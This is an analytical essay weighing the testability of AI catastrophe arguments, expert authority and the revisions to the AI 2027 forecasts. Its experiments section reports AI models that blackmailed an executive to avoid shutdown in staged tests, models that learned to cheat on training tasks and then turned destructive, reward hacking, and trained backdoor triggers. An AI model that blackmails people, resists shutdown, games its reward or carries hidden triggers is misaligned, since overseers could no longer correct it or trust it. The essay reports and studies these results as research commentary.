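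Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody has to produce a hostile superintelligence to show that one is possible, but they reasonably ask that a forecast about it follow from a theory supported by evidence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligence but none about earlier systems. They criticize the book's main chapter on misalignment for offering a fictional conversation between aliens and a story about an imaginary AI company, with almost no experiments.

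An online appendix to the book offers evidence from real models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, flattery of users and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases are what one would expect if AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of them are human behaviors, and rare ones, so they fit a theory of human drives better.

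This rival theory has the same weakness they see in the book. People flatter, cheat, murder and feed the hungry, so almost any chatbot behavior would fit a theory of human drives. S.K., who posted a point-by-point reply on the online forum LessWrong, mentions a stranger case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o took on a persona obsessed with spirals. S.K. also doubts that an AI with human drives would be very reassuring, given what humans have done to one another.

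Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares fit their theory to the evidence afterwards. They say the two did not foresee language models, or that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, yet have always found their theory compatible with the results. Yudkowsky and Soares call today's models "noisy sources of evidence", because developers have trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

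The cookie comparison relies on people already knowing that coworkers almost never poison anyone, and nobody knows that much about superintelligence. But Barnett and colleagues are right that a result does little to support a theory that could have explained the opposite result equally well.

Barnett and colleagues also attack the book's main analogy. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans ended up wanting ice cream, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce wants that are just as surprising. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which hold none of what an animal learns during its life, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, and that it usually produces roughly the values the parents intended. One reader of the essay objected that developers change the connections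 through a simple automatic rule, without knowing what most of the connections do. Either analogy could be right, so experiments on trained models are more useful than more analogies.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book's method is "more theology than science" because it relies on parables and long chains of reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist. Physicists also wrote long arguments about strangelets, which may not exist, but those arguments were scientific because other people could check the steps. The serious part of the theology charge is therefore the earlier objection about missing tests.

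Amodei, who works in the field, makes a related criticism of the traditional argument for AI takeover. According to that argument, power helps with almost any goal, so a model trained on many different tasks would learn to seek power and keep seeking it in the real world. Amodei thinks this "mistakes a vague conceptual argument" for proof. It assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas his company's researchers find that models take on various humanlike characters from their training text. He adds that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about these systems turn out to be wrong.

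He is still worried, for a reason that requires fewer assumptions. Models behave in many strange ways that nobody planned, and some of these behaviors will be persistent and some will be destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game where the goal is to wipe out the other players. This argument is more believable than a law that all capable AI seeks power, but harder to refute, because he doesn't predict which strange behavior will occur.

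### Is the claim of safety any easier to test?

Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no decisive test because developers can try out their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work "on the first try" on AI that is strong enough. S.K. similarly argues that it means little that today's models haven't tried to take over, since none of them could succeed.

Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be a sharp line between weak and strong AI. They expect a long middle period in which AI, like Microsoft, can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and in which people will notice problems and fix them. The book compares AI to dragons that turn on their owners once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues dismiss this comparison because dragons don't exist, but their own main example, humans engineered over many generations to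 be far more intelligent, is also hypothetical.

Defenders of the doom argument can also point to a successful prediction. Yudkowsky and others expected machines with broad abilities when many people thought them impossible, and those machines are arriving. Enthusiasts who expected the same machines to bring paradise deserve the same credit, so the prediction's success doesn't favor doom over paradise.

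Another supposed success concerns reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for this, citing a 1998 paper on a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the program for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. The problem was well known before Yudkowsky wrote about it. That weakens his claim to special insight but supports the broader worry, since researchers have seen the same kind of failure in very different systems for more than 25 years.

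The remaining reply is that nobody has tested the opposite theory either. S.K. argues that anyone who rejects the doom argument has to believe that superintelligence is impossible, that developers can make it safe by testing weaker systems, or that safe behavior will carry over easily from those systems to stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues point out that, from GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions. This is evidence that repeated testing and fixing works, but it all comes from systems that couldn't stop their developers from changing them.

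Critics such as Andreessen ask what could falsify the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is falsifiable in the strict sense, because it would be false if people survived alongside a superintelligence built by current methods. The claim that such a machine would be safe is also falsifiable, because it would be false if the machine killed everyone. The only conclusive test of either claim is to build the machine, which might kill the experimenters. Until then, people can compare only what the two claims lead them to expect from weaker systems.

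A year without a serious AI incident is evidence against the theory that current training produces dangerous aims, but it may be only weak evidence. Suppose someone gives the theory a 20% chance of being true. They put the chance of a year without a serious incident at 80% if the theory is true, because most models are too weak to gain from causing one, and at 95% if it is false. A quiet year should lower their belief in the theory from 20% to about 17%, while a serious incident should raise it to 50%. If those figures stayed the same, ten quiet years in a row would lower it to about 4%.

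It is consistent to learn a lot from one case of blackmail and only a little from a year of good behavior, but not to learn nothing from the good behavior. If a quiet year were equally likely under both theories, an incident would be equally likely under both too, and would prove nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares's word "noisy" allows for some learning. Anyone who treats each new failure as confirmation and each success as irrelevant makes the mistake Barnett and colleagues describe.

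The two theories therefore have the same logical standing, but one may be more plausible than the other. Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that most technologies have become safer through trial and error, and their critics can fairly answer that none of those technologies could work against the people testing them. Which point a reader gives more weight affects the probability they start with, which they then have to revise using experimental results.

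### What experiments have found

The argument for an AI catastrophe through misalignment has several steps, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Step | Observed so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI more capable than people at nearly everything | Rapid gains, including solutions to open problems in mathematics | Whether progress continues that far |
| Training produces behavior that developers did not intend | Many examples, in tests and in public use | Whether it reflects lasting aims |
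| Some AI persistently seeks power or resists shutdown | Blackmail and sabotage in staged tests | How often this would happen elsewhere |
| Developers fail to correct the problem in time | Successful fixes for many known failures | Fixes for unknown failures, or for AI able to resist them |
| The AI overpowers humanity | No direct evidence | Whether any AI could do it |

Unintended behavior is the best-supported step. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a class, training on the same code had no such effect. What the model learned from the code seems to have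 depended on the motive the request implied.

Amodei describes a similar result at Anthropic. Researchers told the company's model, Claude, not to cheat but trained it in environments that rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat and then became destructive in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. When the researchers instead told it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments, the other destructive behavior stopped. Both experiments tested a cause by changing it and watching the effect disappear. The effect also seems to fit Amodei's account of humanlike characters better than the traditional argument that AI will seek power because power is useful.

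The evidence that AI will resist shutdown comes from more artificial tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of trials.

Critics say that such experiments entrap the model, since the researchers wrote the incriminating emails and left few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers will recognize only afterwards, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. This answers part of the criticism. A staged test can show that a behavior is possible, and models from several companies behaved this way. But the 96% rate comes from one carefully built situation,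 and it is almost no guide to how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

Developers have also become better at correcting failures once they know about them. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten measurable problems in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This supports Barnett and colleagues' view that people can make AI safer by finding problems and fixing them. The evidence is limited to failures that someone has already identified and can measure, in models much weaker than the best ones.

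Yudkowsky also expected some fixes of this kind. S.K. quotes him as saying companies have a decent chance of bringing chatbot-induced psychosis under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". Success on known problems is therefore weak evidence against him. A better test would be to fix one set of failures and then measure another set that the developers had not worked on. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the second set should usually improve too. If Yudkowsky is right, it should improve much less, and the gap should grow as models become more capable. Before the experiment, both sides could write down how much improvement they expect.

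## Personal authority and institutional authority

Very few people can run such experiments or judge the results. Everyone else has to decide whom to believe, and critics of AI warnings often say that the believers are following prophets. The usual vocabulary for this charge comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished three reasons why people accept authority as legitimate in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). Under legal authority, often called legal-rational, people obey rules, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief or king because custom has long made the position sacred. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person whom they believe to have exceptional gifts, such as a prophet or a war hero.

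Weber describes a charismatic leader as having disciples rather than officials. They have no salaries or careers, and the leader decides case by case instead of following rules. His authority lasts only while they recognize his gift, and Weber expected it to fade if the leader went too long without proving that gift. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society therefore treats charisma as a relationship rather than a personality trait, so finding out whether a leader has it requires looking at how the followers behave.

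Weber was writing about obedience to commands, whereas a warning is something people believe or disbelieve. He also declined to judge whether anyone's gift was real. He suspected that Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, might have been a swindler, but classed him with the most admired heroes and saviors. Calling someone charismatic in Weber's sense therefore doesn't imply that the person is wrong.

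### How apocalyptic speakers win belief

Stephen O'Leary, a scholar of rhetoric, studied how people who announce the end of the world persuade their audiences. According to Berger's *Ends and Means*, O'Leary wanted scholars to stop treating such beliefs as simply irrational and to consider that the arguments convince people. He found three essential topics in these arguments, "authority, time and evil" (quoted in Estabrooks, 2016, *The African American Apocalyptic as Prophetic Social Protest*). The speaker has to explain why evil flourishes, when it will end and why anyone should believe the explanation. The earliest Christians relied on the prophecies of the apostles and later on texts ascribed to them. Apocalyptic speakers also tend to set a higher authority against the existing one, so official disapproval may do them little harm with an audience that already distrusts officials.

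William Miller, a farmer in upstate New York, relied on arithmetic. The Book of Daniel says that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Ryrie (2017), in *America's Advents*, describes how Miller read the days as years, counted from an order to rebuild Jerusalem in 457 BC, and concluded that Christ would return in 1843. Anyone could check the calculation, which was off by a year because there was no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1. Miller and his colleagues also invited criticism and answered it in print. Reilly (2001), in *The Long View*, contrasts them with Hal Lindsey, who wrote a hugely popular book of prophecy in the 1970s but never did this. Nor did Miller control his own movement. Samuel Snow, an obscure preacher, set its final date, October 22, 1844, and Miller reluctantly accepted it.

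Miller's calculation was remarkably open for a prophecy, but the people who repeated it were testing only his arithmetic. No procedure could show that a day in Daniel means a year, or that cleansing the sanctuary means the return of Christ. Published methods are a sign of risk assessment only if other people can also test the assumptions.

O'Leary later applied his account to Iben Browning's 1990 earthquake forecast, which an official panel had rejected. He found patterns of reasoning typical of religious apocalyptic in the public debate, and used them to dispute the sociologist Daniel Bell's distinction between prophecy and prediction. Prophecy and prediction may well persuade people in the same way, through anxiety, hope and excitement, but they can still differ in how well outsiders can check them. The panel checked Browning's forecast by comparing his dates with the earthquake record.

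### Trust in a person or in a procedure

This marker separates warnings believed out of trust in a person from warnings believed because of procedures that would work whoever ran them, such as review by people free to reject the claim, replication, published methods and the power to overrule a founder. One test is to imagine that the leading figure retires or recants. If every astronomer who tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 had retired, their successors would have calculated the same orbit from the same observations. Harold Camping's followers, however, would have had little reason left to expect Judgment Day in May 2011 if he had changed his mind that April.

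The marker can't require people to stop trusting experts. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that public decision-makers can't avoid relying on expert testimony, and neither can experts when they use results from other fields. Accepting such testimony is normally rational, but it tends to close off debate. Willard doesn't think the solution is for everyone to master every complex field. Good procedures partly solve the problem, because people who can't check a claim can still find out whether someone else was able to check it and free to object.

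### The L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, a series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, had built his own instruments to measure radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock. He believed that rising radon levels could signal a coming earthquake, though seismologists had studied the idea for decades without finding a reliable link. At the end of March, he warned that a damaging earthquake would soon hit Sulmona, a town about 50 km away. None came, and the authorities accused him of spreading alarm.

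On March 31, Italy's Major Risks Commission, a panel of leading scientists and engineers, met in L'Aquila. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television reporter that, according to the scientific community, there was no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. The reporter asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, and he agreed. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake was unlikely but nobody could rule it out. Early on April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some families had given up the local custom of spending the night outdoors after a tremor.

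Giuliani's Sulmona warning named the wrong town and came more than a week early, and people who heeded it might have taken refuge in L'Aquila, where the fatal earthquake struck. An international commission of seismologists later found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of it. Many survivors, however, saw him as a prophet whom the establishment had silenced.

The official reassurance was also wrong. An earthquake's energy grows about 32-fold with each whole step in magnitude, so the earthquake on April 6 released about 2,000 times as much energy as the magnitude 4.1 shock that had alarmed the city on March 30. Small shocks could not have released that much energy, and a swarm slightly raises the chance of a large earthquake. Boschi's answer was the most accurate of the three, but few residents heard it.

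De Bernardinis spoke for an institution whose experts had not yet met. He had the authority of his office, but no procedure supported what he said. In 2012 a court convicted him and six experts of manslaughter. An appeals court acquitted the six in 2014 and reduced his sentence.

### When the source of a claim is evidence

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the ring because of later experiments, and the dream is not evidence either way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) avoids the fallacy by reconstructing three common arguments and assessing them without regard to who made them.

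That approach works when listeners can inspect the whole argument. When they have to take part of it on trust, they can reasonably treat its source as evidence. Suppose one forecaster warns of disaster in 90% of the cases where danger is real and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. A warning from this forecaster has a likelihood ratio of 9. Another forecaster warns 90% of the time in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning provides no evidence of danger. A forecaster's record, incentives and access to information help listeners judge which kind of forecaster they are hearing.

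Discrediting a source removes only the support it gave to a claim. If someone learns that a forecast of rain came from a coin toss, they should go back to the usual chance of rain for the season, not conclude that it will stay dry. The people of L'Aquila had good reason to ignore Giuliani, but not to think they were safe, because an earthquake swarm normally carries a modest risk.

### Yudkowsky's standing

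Barnett and colleagues complain that the AI safety community has "a central figure", Eliezer Yudkowsky, but no central argument. Yudkowsky taught himself instead of going to college, and he owes his influence to his writing. In 2009 he started the online forum LessWrong, where his long series of essays on how to think clearly became the founding texts of what its members call the rationalist movement. His readers recognized his expertise without certification from a university or professional body, much as Weber says followers recognize a leader.

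Other facts fit the charismatic type badly. In 2022, Paul Christiano, who had led AI alignment research at OpenAI, published a long list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, and he remained one of the most respected people in the field. Many people in the movement think doom is far less likely than Yudkowsky does.

The general concern about AI would survive if Yudkowsky recanted. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio would have the same reasons to worry, and researchers could still repeat the experiments on blackmail and cheating. The claim that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone depends on him much more, because he and a few colleagues developed the case for it. Dependence on his personal authority is therefore a fair objection to taking that claim on trust, but a poor objection to the broader concern.

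Critics also point to sect-like groups around the movement. The most notorious is the Zizians, who broke with the mainstream movement and protested against its organizations. Authorities have linked them to six deaths since 2022. In 2021 a former member of Leverage Research, a San Francisco Bay Area organization, described a group that thought it might save the world and whose psychological sessions among colleagues did lasting harm. Ozy Brennan, a writer from within the movement, asked in a 2025 article for the magazine *Asterisk* why it had produced several such groups. Brennan thinks this is partly because the movement's founding texts seem to promise readers an art of thinking that will let them do extraordinary things, and some readers look for a teacher who can deliver it.

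Believing that everyone may soon die could unbalance people whether or not the belief is true, so these groups provide almost no evidence about AI itself. They do give outsiders some reason to discount the movement's internal consensus and look for confirmation elsewhere.

### Official reports, joint statements and outside evaluators

The closest thing to an official assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers have the final say over the contents. The first full edition, in January 2025, covered the possibility that people could lose control of AI. It reported that some experts found this implausible and others thought it likely, while most agreed that the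 systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities. It gave no probability of catastrophe, so anyone who cites it as proof that doom is likely is using an institution's authority to support a claim the institution hasn't made, as De Bernardinis did.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no reasons, method or probability that anyone could review, so its force comes entirely from the personal authority of the people who signed it.

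A statement signed by many experts is stronger evidence if the signatories reached their views independently. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each expert judges such claims correctly 80% of the time. One expert's endorsement raises the probability to 80%, and a second, independent endorsement raises it to 94%. If the second expert merely trusts the first, the probability stays at 80%. Hundreds of AI researchers who read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues therefore provide much weaker evidence than hundreds who judge independently.

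Outside evaluators come closest to meeting this marker. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. It can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Different evaluators could repeat the tests, and a company's founder can't overrule the findings. But the companies still decide who gets access, and evaluators can test only systems that exist.

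### A survey of why experts disagree

If experts disagree about AI risk mainly because they trust different people, their opinions are worth less than if they have weighed the same arguments differently. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning to find out why they disagree. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge. About 10% of those contacted responded.

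Participants said how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Each then read one of four passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI for comparison.

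The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The two groups overlapped, though. Of all participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

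Participants who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more worried. Only 21% had a good or fairly good knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

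Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People may also study safety because they are already worried. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, but this doesn't make astrology true. About ten of the participants were safety researchers, who naturally knew the terms and were much more worried than the others, so they may account for part of the correlation.

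The reading passages were a better test, because Field assigned them at random. If skeptics were unconvinced only because they hadn't heard the arguments, reading one should have changed some minds. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This doesn't refute Field's explanation, since the passages were short and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Skeptics could also attribute worry to a lack of knowledge, because the most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

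Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who are near opposite ends of the debate, both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed on what current AI could do. They differed on how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only the reasons guests gave, which may not be why they hold their views. If the stated reasons are even roughly the real ones, much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence could help answer.

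### Interests on both sides

Marc Andreessen questions the motives of safety experts, but his firm invests in AI companies. The founders of Mechanize dismiss the case for doom, and their business depends on AI progress. Safety charities raise money from worried donors. Pointing out these interests is fair when people ask to be taken at their word, but it doesn't refute any argument they publish in full.

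AI companies that warn about their own products are harder to judge. Tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking causes cancer, and their denials meant little because the companies would have made them either way. A warning that AI could end the world might attract regulators and frighten customers, which would make it an admission against interest. But it also advertises a very powerful product, and might lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Since a company could have reasons to issue the warning whether or not it was true, the warning is weak evidence in either direction. Actions against the company's own interests, such as holding back a profitable model or letting outsiders publish embarrassing results, are stronger evidence.

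In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei worried that companies describing the benefits of AI could sound like propagandists, and he disliked leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that such disclaimers make a speaker seem reasonable, and so strengthen the prophetic authority he claims to reject. Audiences may react this way, but if both claiming and disclaiming the role of prophet count as signs of prophecy, neither is evidence of it.

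### Testimony from insiders

Several insiders issued warnings in the fall of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, and he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

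People who give up well-paid jobs to issue a warning are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong. Resignations are also a skewed sample of employees' views, because contented employees don't announce that they are staying. If a company has 2,000 employees and 1% of them think it reckless, 20 people may leave with alarming statements even if the other 1,980 are right to disagree.

Insiders deserve the most trust about what they have seen. Robinson was in a good position to observe how OpenAI handled safety, and other employees, documents or an outside evaluator could confirm or contradict his account. Coxon's warning about extinction is a forecast, and working at Anthropic gave him much less of an advantage in making it. Both kinds of testimony begin as personal evidence and become institutional only when someone else can investigate them and publish the result.

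That depends partly on what employees are free to tell outsiders. OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. If so, evaluators would also find it harder to learn what to look for.

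Evan Hubinger's estimate attracted attention because he leads alignment science at Anthropic. But the figure, more than 10% within a decade, was his own and didn't come from a company procedure. Someone else in the same post might say 1% or 50%. His published experiments depend less on his position because other researchers can repeat them. In 2024, he and his colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. Outside evaluators with access to those models can test that judgment, but they can't yet test his ten-year forecast.

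## Revising a forecast and rescuing a prophecy

Harold Camping predicted that Judgment Day would come on May 21, 2011. When the day passed without incident, he said that a spiritual judgment had taken place and that the world would physically end on October 21. His only new information was that his prediction had failed. Astronomers also changed their estimate several times within a few weeks when calculating the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, but they did so because they had learned more about the asteroid's position.

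In the 1970s, the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when people may reasonably rescue a theory from a failed prediction. He thought scientists work within research programmes, each with a core of ideas its supporters won't give up and other assumptions they can change. In the nineteenth century, for example, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed.

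Protecting a theory is therefore not unscientific in itself. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the changes its supporters make lead them to predict new facts, some of which turn out to be true. He called it degenerating if the changes only explain away failures, and he put Marxism in this group because its supporters kept explaining afterwards why revolutions had not happened where they expected them. Camping's October date was a new prediction, but it failed too. Lakatos set no time limit for a degenerating programme to recover, so his distinction is more useful for judging years of revisions than a single one.

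### How an honest forecast moves

A forecaster who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

In the earlier example, someone gives a 20% chance to the theory that AI training produces dangerous aims. On those figures, there is a 92% chance of a quiet year, which would lower the estimate to about 17%, and an 8% chance of a serious incident, which would raise it to 50%. The weighted average is still 20%, because the likely small fall balances the unlikely large rise. Someone whose estimate moves the same way after every piece of news is either reacting too slowly or not really responding to the news.

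Forecasts of dates can seem to break this rule. Suppose an event is certain to happen between 2026 and 2045 and is equally likely in each year. It has an even chance of happening by the end of 2035, which is the median date. If nothing has happened by the end of 2030, 15 of the 20 years remain, and the median becomes mid-2038. If nothing has happened by the end of 2040, it becomes mid-2043. The forecaster has kept the same theory, though a newspaper could report each change as another delay.

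The average date follows the rule. At the start, the event had a 25% chance of coming by the end of 2030, with an average date of mid-2028, and a 75% chance of coming later, with an average date of mid-2038. The weighted average is again the end of 2035. The medians that people hear about tend to move later because nobody needs to revise a forecast once the event has happened.

How fast a median date should move later depends on the original spread of dates. In this example, it moves two and a half years later in the first five years, so the wait shrinks from ten years to seven and a half. The re-dated climate forecasts stayed about twenty years away for half a century. A forecaster can honestly report a constant wait if the event is equally likely to happen in any year that it hasn't happened yet. With a 5% chance each year, the median is always about 13.5 years away. But a constant wait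 is hard to reconcile with a theory that the event is getting closer.

As years pass without the event, a forecaster should also become less confident that it will happen at all, whereas a prophet sets a new date and remains just as sure. Suppose the forecaster had given the event only an 80% chance of happening in those 20 years, spread evenly across them. After five years without it, the chance that it happens by 2045 falls to 75%, and after fifteen years it falls to 50%.

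These points suggest several questions to ask about any revised forecast. Did the forecaster publish the full range of dates beforehand, and name the observations that would change the forecast? Have the revisions gone in both directions? Has the forecaster's confidence in the outcome changed as well as the date?

### The original forecasts behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI turns on humanity around 2030. In the other, people keep control of AI, but a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

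*AI 2027* places the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. They kept the earlier year because he still thought it the most likely one, and because changing the scenario would have been annoying. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year often comes before the median. Other team members expected slower progress, and the post suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

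Eli Lifland, another author, gave a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do the best human coder's work on AI research faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters predicted. Anyone who read the supporting documents could see how uncertain and divided the authors were. But far more people saw the title, which gave a single year with no range, so the authors bear some responsibility for the later confusion.

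### Nineteen months of revisions

From January 2026 the team mostly forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestones in the table differ, so the first and last rows are not directly comparable with the others.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
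| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion, 2028 | Superhuman coder, 2030 | Original forecasts |
| January 2026 | Automated coder, late 2029 | Automated coder, early 2032 | A new model; progress slower than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Better measurements, new AI models, a faster trend |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two more methods, based on coding speed and revenue |
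| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, likely in 2027 | The same | METR's report on Anthropic |

Criticism caused some of the early delays. In 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. One version of the model assumed that the length of tasks AI could do would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take only 50, so the AI's abilities become infinite on a fixed date however weak it is at the start. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal for sharing the code and giving the authors a chance to respond. That July Lifland moved his median forecast from 2031 to 2033 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. He cited corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers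 down.

The accusation that the team simply moves the date was loudest in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's headline, "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", made the revised forecast sound like a postponed apocalypse. The new forecast put superintelligence in 2034 and gave no date for the destruction of humanity. Kokotajlo replied that the team's dates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still".

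Three months later, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reminded readers that the team had promised to revise "in both directions". The change is good evidence against the accusation, since someone who only postpones a date to avoid embarrassment has no reason to bring it forward. The team's starting theory also implied that the median date would move later if nothing happened, so the evidence had to outweigh that effect.

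*AI 2027* also included interim predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo converts the pace directly into a date for the automated coder, which would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

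They also listed their misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies had not reached the security level of the scenario's fictional company. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a survey. In Lakatos's terms, the programme's record on capabilities looks progressive, because they predicted rapid automation of coding, which most people did not expect, and much of that happened.

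One weakness of the grading is that the August evaluation dropped some expired predictions from 2025. Kokotajlo was encouraged that three methods of forecasting the automated coder, based on task length, coding speed and revenue, gave similar dates. But he chose the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the authors could have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

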